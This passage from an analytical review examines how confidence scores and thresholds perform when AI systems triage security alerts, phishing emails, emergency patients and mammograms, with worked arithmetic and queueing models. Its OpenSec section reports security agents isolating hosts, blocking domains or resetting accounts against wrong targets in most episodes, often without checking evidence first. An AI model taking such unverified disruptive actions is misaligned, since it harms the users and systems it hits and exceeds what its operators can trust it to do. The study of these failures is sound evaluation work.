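The mix of cases in this study is very different from an ordinary alert queue. Khanna and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the test detections to general-purpose LLMs. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 47.0% of the malicious ones and 97.2% of the benign ones, and its overall accuracy was 66.6%. If *m* is the malicious share,

0.470*m* + 0.972(1 − *m*) = 0.666,

so *m* is about 61%. The figures for the other models give about the same answer.

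At that rate, 98% precision on closures is a demanding target, because closing every alert would be right only 39% of the time. The same policy would meet the target in the example SOC.

If the full test set had the same mix, the calibrated system's high tier closed about 4.2% of the malicious detections. At the same rates, the example SOC would close 6,415 harmless alerts and about four attacks a day. Attacks would make up 0.07% of its closures, which is within its 0.1% limit. A system whose error rate is unacceptable at CrowdStrike could therefore be worth using elsewhere.

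This calculation assumes that attacks and harmless alerts look the same in both queues, which is probably false. A queue of mostly malicious alerts has probably been filtered, which would leave the harmless alerts that most resemble attacks. In an ordinary queue, harmless alerts may be easier to recognise, but attacks may be harder.

### Agents that search for evidence

CrowdStrike's classifier works from a fixed record, but an analyst or an LLM agent with access to the SOC's logs can search for more evidence. *From Investigation Failures* (October 2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH, which tests such agents by replaying four days of recorded activity from a network under attack. The agent receives one alert at a time and can query the surrounding logs before closing or escalating it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the main test, 225 came from attacks.

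The study compared five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The simplest ran up to three searches and then gave a verdict. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the other four missed more, up to 70.2%. In Canale's simulation, LLMs kept a similar share of attacks, 31% to 44%, from reaching analysts.

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, but 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong address or hour. Because most alerts are harmless, closing an alert after finding nothing is usually correct. Investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attack alerts.

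Asking an agent to review its own verdict made verdicts less accurate overall. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, although nobody would check a closed alert.

### AIDA

The same paper describes a new system, AIDA, which splits the work among several agents. A Strategist plans the searches and proposes a verdict. An Adversary, which cannot see the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradicting evidence or gaps in the evidence. A Judge then decides or asks for another round. The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can close one only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

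AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless. It made twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. On a second recorded attack, it missed one of the 20 real alerts among 337. With so few real alerts, the true miss rate there could be as high as 22%.

Most of the improvement in catching attacks seems to come from the Strategist rather than the debate. On a sample of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the Adversary and Judge reduced false alarms from five to one. The Strategist's instructions may matter more than the debate, because they require it to record a search that finds nothing as an open question unless that result supports a harmless explanation. The researchers had adjusted the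 agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may also have helped.

AIDA supports basing closures on something other than the model's confidence. The Strategist states a confidence score, but the Judge does not apply a threshold to it. The Adversary rated the strength of each challenge from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.2 or lower in all 1,216 cases where the Judge accepted the Strategist's proposal, and 0.8 or higher in all 31 cases where the Judge reversed it, so a threshold on this rating would have given the same answers. Every reversal was correct. The Judge could see the ratings, so it may have just followed them.

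Fixed rules also do unrealistically well on this benchmark. Two detection rules, both triggered by errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms, better than AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known to choose this policy before seeing the labels, and web-server errors in a real SOC often have innocent causes. But because two rules produced nearly all the attack alerts, those alerts represent only a few kinds of evidence, and AIDA's low miss rate may not carry over to more varied attacks.

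### Agents that act too soon

Some agents can also take action against an attack. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested agents that could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account during a simulated break-in. The agent has 15 steps, and the attack advances unless the agent contains it. The paper covers four models. Barnes's later post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), gives results for eight as of 19 February, with 40 episodes each:

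| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 |
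| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 |

Barnes misleadingly calls the third column a false-positive rate and describes these as episodes the models should have left alone. Every episode includes a real attack, and the models usually contained the right target as well as a wrong one, so the figures do not measure how often the models would act on a harmless alert.

The models with the lowest rates of wrong containment often took no containment action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data theft stage in all 15. It made a wrong containment in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 62% for GPT-5.2 Codex.

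OpenSec measures restraint and does not collect confidence scores, so it cannot show whether a confidence threshold would have prevented the mistakes. It does offer some support for a fixed rule. Depending on the model, agents took between 28% and 73% of their containment actions without first retrieving trustworthy evidence about the target, and software could block such actions automatically. But this would not be enough, because Sonnet 4.6 checked its targets most often and still took a wrong containment action in nearly every episode.

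A higher token limit or extended reasoning might change these results. According to the project's leaderboard (OpenSec, 2026), each response had a limit of 600 tokens, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without extended reasoning.

### A model that would not say "benign"

The opposite failure appears in a test by Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. Their system chooses searches, summarises the results and gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. They ran it 100 times on half an hour of logs from a web server under attack, and 100 times on half an hour of normal activity from the same server:

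| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Normal activity called benign | Normal activity called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-5-mini made no wrong final decisions, but it would not have closed any alerts. It met any limit on missed attacks the same way as the classifier in Li's paper that deferred everything. Li's minimum action rate addresses this weakness.

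The same result could also support using corrected scores, because GPT-5-mini called the attack malicious every time and the normal activity uncertain every time. If this held on other alerts, a SOC could learn from labelled cases that "uncertain" from this model means low risk, and close those alerts. But the test contains only two situations, repeated 100 times each, so it shows that the model is consistent but not how often it would be right about a new alert. Its verdict of "uncertain" may also have been reasonable, because the imaginary alert that started each investigation only mentioned suspicious behaviour.

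### Phishing emails and malware

Emails are easier to collect and label than intrusions. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used about 40,000 of them to compare ordinary corrections with a conformal threshold. The goal was to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. On the test emails, the methods gave:

| Model and method | Phishing and spam caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
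|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, uncorrected, temperature or isotonic | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, conformal | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, uncorrected, temperature or isotonic | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o, conformal | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, conformal | 99.5% | 0.6% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did not change the two LLMs' decisions. Claude used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, and these corrections could change the scores' values but could not separate emails that shared a score. Shared scores probably also explain why Claude exceeded the target, since a cut-off can easily land on a score that many emails have. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for the jump from 1% to 4% to be chance.

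The conformal method met the target for all three models by moving to a stricter cutoff score, which made it miss more phishing. Averaging three GPT-4o answers, each generated with some randomness, gave 105 different scores. With these averaged scores, the conformal threshold caught 73.2% of the phishing and spam, compared with 28.5% for a single such answer. More varied scores therefore helped more than changing how the threshold was set.

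These results favour error bounds over simple corrections, though the bound limits only false alarms. This protects analysts' time, but it does not limit how many phishing emails get through. BERT's near-perfect score may also be misleading. The emails came from several public collections, and a simple classifier could identify an email's collection 97.7% of the time, so BERT may have learned to recognise the collections rather than phishing.

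*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with three LLMs on 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing. The models received the sender, the subject line and a few features such as the number of spelling mistakes, but not the message itself. Jev had the highest accuracy of the four (79.7%) and the lowest calibration error, though that error was still large (0.159). It caught 98% of the phishing emails but also flagged 38% of the legitimate ones.

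If Jev had the same error rates in a mailbox with 1% phishing, only about 2.5% of the emails it flagged would be phishing. It would clear about 61% of all mail, and about 0.03% of those cleared emails would be phishing. A SOC could therefore get more use from Jev's "legitimate" verdicts than from its "phishing" verdicts, after checking both on its own mail.

Malware detectors that are not language models can also give confident but badly wrong scores on unfamiliar files. Canale tested a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. On files made with familiar software tools, it caught 99.92% of malware while flagging 0.1% of harmless files. Canale then trained it without any harmless programs made with one common set of tools. The network gave 18% of those programs a malware score above 0.999, and no threshold could catch any malware without flagging more than 1% of them. A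 model that used structural features of the files still caught 99.2% of malware. A correction fitted on the familiar files would not have revealed the problem.

### Simpler models and live operations

Prompted LLMs do not always beat methods that need much less computation. Rieger and colleagues gave 178 labelled alerts to eight LLMs and also trained conventional classifiers to separate real alerts from false ones. Several LLMs caught most of the real alerts, but a linear support vector machine, a simple, long-established method, had the best F1 score. The LLMs did worse at assigning priorities. Some caught most of the serious alerts, but only by rating many minor ones as serious too.

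*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) is more favourable to LLMs. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in two sets of alerts and did well on the real attacks. One set had 50 attacks but the other had only five, and a perfect result on five would be compatible with a true miss rate of 45%.

Results from live operations are scarcer. Banstola and colleagues tested an LLM assistant on eight real tickets from their university SOC. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report, and a researcher working as an analyst made the decision. The researcher did each ticket both with and without the assistant, and the tickets took 36% less time in total with it. The saving was 56% on tickets the researcher had already done by hand, but only 4% on tickets done with the assistant first. The study also doesn't show whether tickets could be closed automatically, because a person still checked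 every report.

*CORTEX* (2025) mentions AACT, a system by Turcotte and colleagues that learns to imitate analysts' past actions and closes alerts automatically. It groups AACT with systems that have low reported rates of missed attacks. But a system that imitates analysts will also learn to close alerts for the kinds of attack they overlooked. If the researchers count misses against the analysts' own decisions, those attacks will not appear as errors.

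Analysts' labels can also change. *REFINE* (2026) argues that triage criteria shift over time, and cites interviews by Kokulu and colleagues in which SOC managers and analysts disagreed. Some of the drop in precision at CrowdStrike could come from such a shift, but the published figures are not enough to separate it from a change in the attacks.

Even small labelling mistakes matter when the error rate is very low. Suppose the example SOC checks 3,000 closed alerts, of which three are attacks, and its analysts wrongly label 1% of the harmless alerts as malicious. They would report about 33 attacks, so the SOC would estimate an error rate about 11 times the true one. It would need to review every reported attack again, more carefully, but this would still miss attacks that the first analyst labelled harmless.

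## Evidence from clinical triage

An emergency department has to rank its patients, which takes more than two labels. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. The nurse or doctor goes through these steps in order:

1. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, is level 1.
2. A patient who is at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2.
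3. For everyone else, staff estimate how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
4. If a level 3 patient has dangerous vital signs, such as very low blood oxygen, staff consider moving the patient up to level 2.

Under-triage gives a patient too low a priority, so a sick person waits. Over-triage gives too high a priority and can delay care for someone who needs it more. A single confidence score does not show which of the two mistakes is more likely. Suppose a model places two patients at level 3 with 80% confidence:

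| Patient | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| B | 2% | 80% | 18% |

If placing a patient one level too low is ten times as bad as placing them one level too high, patient A should go to level 2 and patient B should stay at level 3.

As with rare attacks, one calibration figure for all cases can hide a dangerous failure. A model that always states 80% confidence would have an ECE of zero if it were right about 765 of 850 less urgent patients but only 35 of the 150 at levels 1 and 2. A hospital therefore needs to check calibration at each boundary between levels, for example by comparing the stated chance that a patient belongs at level 1 or 2 with how often patients given that chance do belong there.

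### Sixteen LLMs at a German hospital

The largest study of LLMs' confidence in emergency triage is *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, June 2026). It used the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Specialised nurses had recorded an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level for each patient.

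The study measures agreement with the nurses by quadratic weighted kappa, which is

1 − (average squared distance between the two levels) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one, but under-triage and over-triage count the same.

Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and agreement was moderate or worse for most models. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most were overconfident. If the model with the highest ECE was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 36 percentage points above its accuracy. The models also had to choose between the emergency department and an urgent care practice, which is the decision closest to a release. No model's kappa on this choice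 exceeded 0.30.

When Benning and colleagues repeated the task, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases. A patient's priority could therefore depend on which run the hospital used. The hospital could run each case several times and send the patient to a nurse if the priority changed.

*Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, an unsigned document that appears to be the study's supplement, contains the instructions for stating confidence. The model must return a triage level, a destination and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one reply, and must lower the confidence when values are missing. In one of three worked examples, the correct answer for a patient with four months of shoulder pain is level 4, with a confidence of 30. The correct answers in the other two have a confidence of 70. Most models were overconfident, even though imitating these examples would have made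 them cautious.

### What stepwise prompting changed

The highest kappa, 0.747, came from a stepwise method. According to the prompt document, software asked GPT-5.1, with reasoning set to high, up to four questions about each patient. The questions covered the need for a lifesaving intervention, high-risk signs, the number of resources needed and the vital signs, and each included the relevant guidelines. The LLM only had to judge the facts that determine the triage level, and fixed code then assigned the level from its answers.

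Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of structure seems to matter more than a model's architecture or size. Some of the gain could still come from GPT-5.1 itself.

The decision tree in the document differs from the ESI in two places. A patient who needs one resource and has normal vital signs goes to level 5 instead of level 4. A patient who needs several resources stays at level 3 even with dangerous vital signs, which removes one of the index's protections against under-triage. The second question, about high-risk signs, might still identify such a patient.

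The stepwise prompts also do not ask for a confidence score, so the method that agreed best with the nurses gives a hospital nothing to calibrate. The hospital could estimate a probability for each step by repeating the questions. If the chance of a "yes" is *a* for the first question and *b* for the second, the chance that the patient belongs at level 1 or 2 is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

With *a* = 2% and *b* = 10%, this is 11.8%. Hospitals could check such figures more easily than SOCs can, because a nurse already assigns a triage level to every patient.

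### Seven LLMs in Thessaloniki

A Greek study had more patients but did not ask the models for their confidence. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven LLMs 39,375 cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The reference was the level assigned by one of 25 emergency doctors. In the last column, a shift of 0.5 would mean that the model rated patients half a level more urgent than the doctors did, on average:

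| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the doctor | Shift towards urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek matched the doctor's exact level far more often, presumably because Gemini's mistakes were smaller. DeepSeek's result excludes the 9.6% of cases where the model gave an unusable answer, such as the name of a nonexistent clinic. In live triage, staff would have to handle those 3,794 patients themselves.

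The average difference between a model's urgency ratings and doctors' ratings gives little information about which patients are at risk. GPT-5 Instant rated patients slightly more urgent than doctors did, but when asked who should be admitted to hospital, it identified fewer than 25% of the patients doctors admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75%, with a specificity of about 76%.

The models were better at identifying the affected part of the body than the urgency of the case. Claude's F1 score was 0.872 for referrals to the eye clinic but only 0.185 for the shock room, which takes the most critical patients. Nedos and colleagues suggest that missing vital signs in some records made urgency harder to judge.

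All seven models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but on 50 constructed cases. The Greek and German kappas are not directly comparable, because the hospitals had different patient mixes and used different kinds of staff to set the reference levels.

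### Patients who have not said enough

A nurse can ask another question before choosing a triage level. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise when they need to ask one. Jev and four LLMs received partial patient histories and chose between urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care, and asking for more information. The LLMs answered with reasoning switched off or minimised, so they might do better with more reasoning.

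The main test had 135 decisions from 62 cases, and more information was needed in 37 of them. The last row is a baseline that ignores the patient and always gives the four labels' shares in a separate set of cases. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four options, so giving each option 25% would score 0.75:

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | Recognised the need for information, of 37 |
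|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.226 | 0.610 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.133 | 0.630 | 3 |
| GPT Sol | 0.241 | 0.632 | 10 |
| GPT Luna | 0.203 | 0.667 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.317 | 0.793 | 0 |
| Fixed label shares | 0.009 | 0.730 | 0 |

The predictor that uses no patient information has the best expected calibration error (ECE), but the Brier score correctly ranks it below all the models except Gemini.

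Jev and DeepSeek each recognised 22 of the 26 urgent cases, so they struggled mostly with cases that lacked information. Jev did much better when You and colleagues asked it separately whether it had enough information, recognising 36 of the 37 cases that lacked it. But it also asked for more information in 53 or 54 of the other 98 cases, depending on the answer format. In live triage, that would mean asking further questions of more than half of the patients who had already given enough information.

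A stricter threshold, chosen on other cases to keep needless questions to 10%, identified 26 of the 37. Needless questions rose to 15 of 98 (15%), but with so few cases the excess over 10% could be due to chance.

The models did better in a second test, which used 453 full conversations about possible emergencies and the majority opinion of physicians as the reference. Jev sent none of the 134 patients without an emergency to immediate emergency care, and GPT Sol sent three.

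### When the correct answer is a nurse's opinion

If nurses supply the labels, "90% confident in level 3" can at best mean a 90% chance that a nurse would choose level 3, which may not be the right level for the patient. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 US hospitals and estimated that staff gave the wrong priority in about a third of them. Staff recognised 66% of critically ill patients.

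Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients are critically ill and nurses recognise 20 of them. A model that copied the nurses exactly would have a kappa of 1 and could be perfectly calibrated against their labels, but it would miss ten critically ill patients. A model that recognised all 30 would appear to have over-triaged ten.

Nurses' mistakes can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence and is right for 95% of patients, nurses are right for 85%, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the nurses'. Both will be right for about 81% of patients, so the model will appear about 14 points overconfident when judged against the nurses. This could explain part of the overconfidence in the German study, but probably not the whole 36-point gap.

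Some labels are more reliable than others. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* uses three sets of labels: nurses' first assessments, Korean records on which experts later agreed, and a small collection of teaching cases from the ESI handbook. Expert consensus removes some individual errors, but experts who see only the triage notes can still miss what the notes leave out.

### Judging triage by what happened next

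In a Hong Kong study, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested two setups of DeepSeek-V3 on the same 236 cases from one hospital, which uses a five-category system similar to the ESI. One setup had only a prompt. The other also retrieved sections of the local triage guidelines and similar past cases.

Senior nurses, who could not see the original category, agreed on a reference category for each patient. The researchers also followed up 226 patients. They counted 130 courses as severe, which included patients who needed hospital admission or substantial acute treatment, and 96 as mild. A good triage system should put the severe courses in categories 1 to 3 and the mild ones in categories 4 and 5:

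| Who set the priority | Same category as senior nurses | Severe courses in categories 1–3 | Mild courses in categories 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | – | 117 of 130 | 78 of 96 |
| LLM with a prompt only | 54.2% | 122 of 130 | 66 of 96 |
| LLM with retrieval | 80.2% | 124 of 130 | 77 of 96 |

The prompt-only LLM looked better when measured by outcomes than by agreement with the senior nurses. It matched them on barely half the patients, but it gave a high enough priority to slightly more of the severe cases than the first nurse did, though it also over-triaged more. The version with retrieval recognised significantly more of the severe cases than the first nurse and did about as well on the mild ones.

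Which system is better depends on the costs. Wong and Wong calculate a harm index that gives 2 points when a patient with a moderately severe course lands in categories 4 or 5, and 1 point when a mild case lands in categories 1 to 3. A patient with the most severe kind of course would count 5 points, but no system put any of those in the lowest categories. The totals were 31 for the LLM with retrieval, 44 for the first nurse and 46 for the prompt-only LLM. If the dangerous error counted as *w* points instead of 2, the last two totals would be

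13*w* + 18 for the nurse, and 8*w* + 30 for the LLM.

The prompt-only LLM does better than the nurse once *w* exceeds 2.4. Many hospitals would probably consider delaying care for such a patient more than 2.4 times as bad as over-triaging a mild case.

Even the best system put some severe cases in the categories that wait longest. Of the 83 patients whom the LLM with retrieval put in the lowest two categories, six (7%) had severe courses, compared with 13 of 91 (14%) for the nurse. Patients in those categories typically wait about four hours at this hospital, compared with about half an hour in category 3. These rates might be acceptable for deciding who waits, but not for sending people home unseen.

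The sample was small, and only 13 patients had the most severe clinical course, so the true rate at which a system puts such patients in the lowest categories could still be as high as 21%. The LLM also relied on a nurse's notes, much as ConfTriage relied on radiologists' ratings, so the results do not show how well it would perform without a nurse to examine the patient.

Outcomes are an imperfect reference too. Quick treatment may keep a patient from becoming severely ill, which makes a correct urgent rating look like over-triage. Admission is also a doctor's decision, which the triage category may influence. Someone with a broken arm may need prompt pain relief and still go home the same day. A hospital would therefore do best to check a score against both expert opinion and later outcomes, and to review the cases where the two differ.

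### A risk model that can answer "don't know"

Older kinds of machine learning have had more testing than LLMs, and on larger samples. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, built a model that predicts where patients will go after the emergency department. It is not an LLM. It uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, with a conformal layer that lets it abstain. The data came from 560,486 visits to three hospitals between 2014 and 2017, of which 56,000 were used as a test:

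| Setting | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 60% confidence | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90% confidence | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Sensitivity is higher partly because it is calculated only over the patients the model gave an answer for. If the positive class is admission, the model without abstention wrongly predicts that 280 of every 1,000 admitted patients will not be admitted. At the 90% setting, it makes this error for at most 120 of them, and fewer if it answers "don't know" for some of the 1,000. Staff must then make the decision for about a third of all patients without a prediction.

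This study had far more labels than the lung cancer audit, whose threshold was based on 31 patients. Its target was also easier to record than urgency, since hospitals know where every patient went. But predicting that someone will go home is different from judging that they can safely wait. An LLM with the same abstention layer might also have to abstain much more often.

### Trials that changed what people read

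None of the LLM studies above changed how a hospital treated its patients, but randomised trials have tested older risk models. In Sweden, for example, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026) randomised patients waiting for a low-priority ambulance. Dispatchers had a machine-learning risk score for some patients and followed their usual practice for the rest.

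The strongest evidence on routing by score comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that used image-analysis software, not an LLM. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

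The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This tests the cases that triage usually loses sight of, because a woman with a "clear" mammogram still counts if she later develops cancer. The results were:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
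| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the AI group's interval cancer rate to the other group's was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group, so the result only just rules out an unacceptable increase. The study needed more than 100,000 women to show this because interval cancers are rare, with only about 175 across both groups. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44.2%.

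CoDoC was tested on old readings, but in MASAI the software changed what radiologists did. The trial supports using a ranking to decide how much human attention a case gets, but not closing cases unread, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the help with detection.

### Leaving mammograms unread

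AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, left low-risk mammograms unread by humans. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* describes a plan for radiologists to read only exams with an AI score above 7. The trial included 31,301 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy excluded two thirds of the exams from human reading.

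According to a summary on cancer.fr, the strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it called back 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's standard for recalls. Part of the rise in detection may come from those extra recalls. The higher detection rate does not show how many cancers were in the unread mammograms.

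Researchers sometimes choose such cut-offs by how much work they save, rather than by weighing the harm of a miss against the effort of a review. The review article *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation that cleared every exam with a score of 3 or less, because this would remove about half of the exams from reading. A hospital that sets its cut-off this way must find out separately how many cancers it will miss.

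The same scores can speed up care instead of reducing it. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a programme that used a risk model to give high-risk women a faster evaluation. If such a model wrongly rates a woman as low-risk, she still gets the usual care, so the mistake harms her less than leaving her mammogram unread would.

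Cut-offs in screening also need rechecking, as they do in a SOC. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, compared version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. Version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly changed, at 45.0% and 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have been in mammograms that only one radiologist read, though some of those tumours may not have been visible yet.

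Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 stored mammograms but needed a new threshold when it was used live at 12 sites, where its output did not affect patient care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* attributes the need for a new threshold to a shift in the data distribution.

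## How errors in confidence travel through a queue shared with people

If a model overestimates the probability that alerts are harmless, the system closes some that people should have read, and nobody looks at them again. If it underestimates that probability, analysts spend time on deferred alerts that the system could have safely closed.

Suppose 400 of the SOC's 10,000 daily alerts each have a true attack risk of 0.5%, but the model estimates 0.05%. That is below the 0.1% limit, so the system closes them all. On average, two of them are attacks, which cost 100,000 in total, while reading all 400 would have cost 20,000. The queue also gets shorter, so the mistake looks like a gain in efficiency. Another 150 alerts each have a true risk of 0.08%, but the model estimates 0.12%, so the system sends them to analysts, who soon notice the extra work. A manager who responds mainly to complaints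 about workload will correct the underconfidence and may make the overconfidence worse.

### What 150 extra alerts do to the queue

The analysts can review 2,000 alerts a day. If the system defers 18% of the 10,000 alerts, they review 1,800, and their utilisation (the share of their capacity in use) is 0.90. The 150 extra alerts raise the deferral rate to 19.5% and utilisation to 0.975. In the simplest queue model, the average number of alerts waiting or under review is

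ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is utilisation. This gives 9 alerts at 0.90 and 39 at 0.975. The workload has grown by only 8%, but the spare capacity that absorbs busy spells has fallen from 200 reviews a day to 50. If the system defers 20% or more, the queue keeps growing.

The model treats the team as one fast reviewer who works around the clock and takes alerts in order of arrival. It also assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary widely. Real alerts often come in bursts, which makes queues longer. More regular review times make them shorter. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula for the average wait before a review starts that allows for this:

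wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time,

where *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The simplest model has *c* = 1. The eight tickets that Banstola and colleagues timed took between 9 and 18 minutes each by hand, which gives a *c*² of only about 0.07. With reviews that regular, waits would be little more than half as long, but the first factor would still rise from 9 to 39.

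If each review takes an hour, the SOC needs about 83 analysts at work at any time. The average number of alerts waiting for a free analyst would then rise from two or three to about 30. The average wait would be about 20 minutes, which many SOCs could tolerate. The larger danger is that the SOC would have little spare capacity left. Another error of the same size would bring the workload to 2,100 alerts a day, and the backlog would grow by 100 every day.

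Overconfidence can also lengthen the queue, because missed attacks create more work later. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain errors that the check misses and that take more than two hours to repair on average. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet if people were busy half the time without AI, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only if people were busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

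The SOC has 2,000 hours of analyst time a day and uses 1,800 of them for reviews that take an hour each. If it misses five attacks a day and each takes the same analysts 40 hours to clean up, cleanup uses the remaining 200 hours.

### When the score also sets the order

Most SOCs don't review alerts strictly in order of arrival. If they review the alerts with the highest danger scores first, the average wait stays the same, provided that reviews take equally long, but low-scoring alerts account for most of the total waiting time. With two priority levels, and analysts who finish one alert before taking the next, a low-priority alert waits on average 1 / (1 − ρ) times as long as a high-priority one, where ρ is the analysts' utilisation. The ratio is 10 at a utilisation of 0.90 and 40 at 0.975. An attack with a wrongly low score therefore waits much longer if underconfidence about other alerts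 has already filled the queue.

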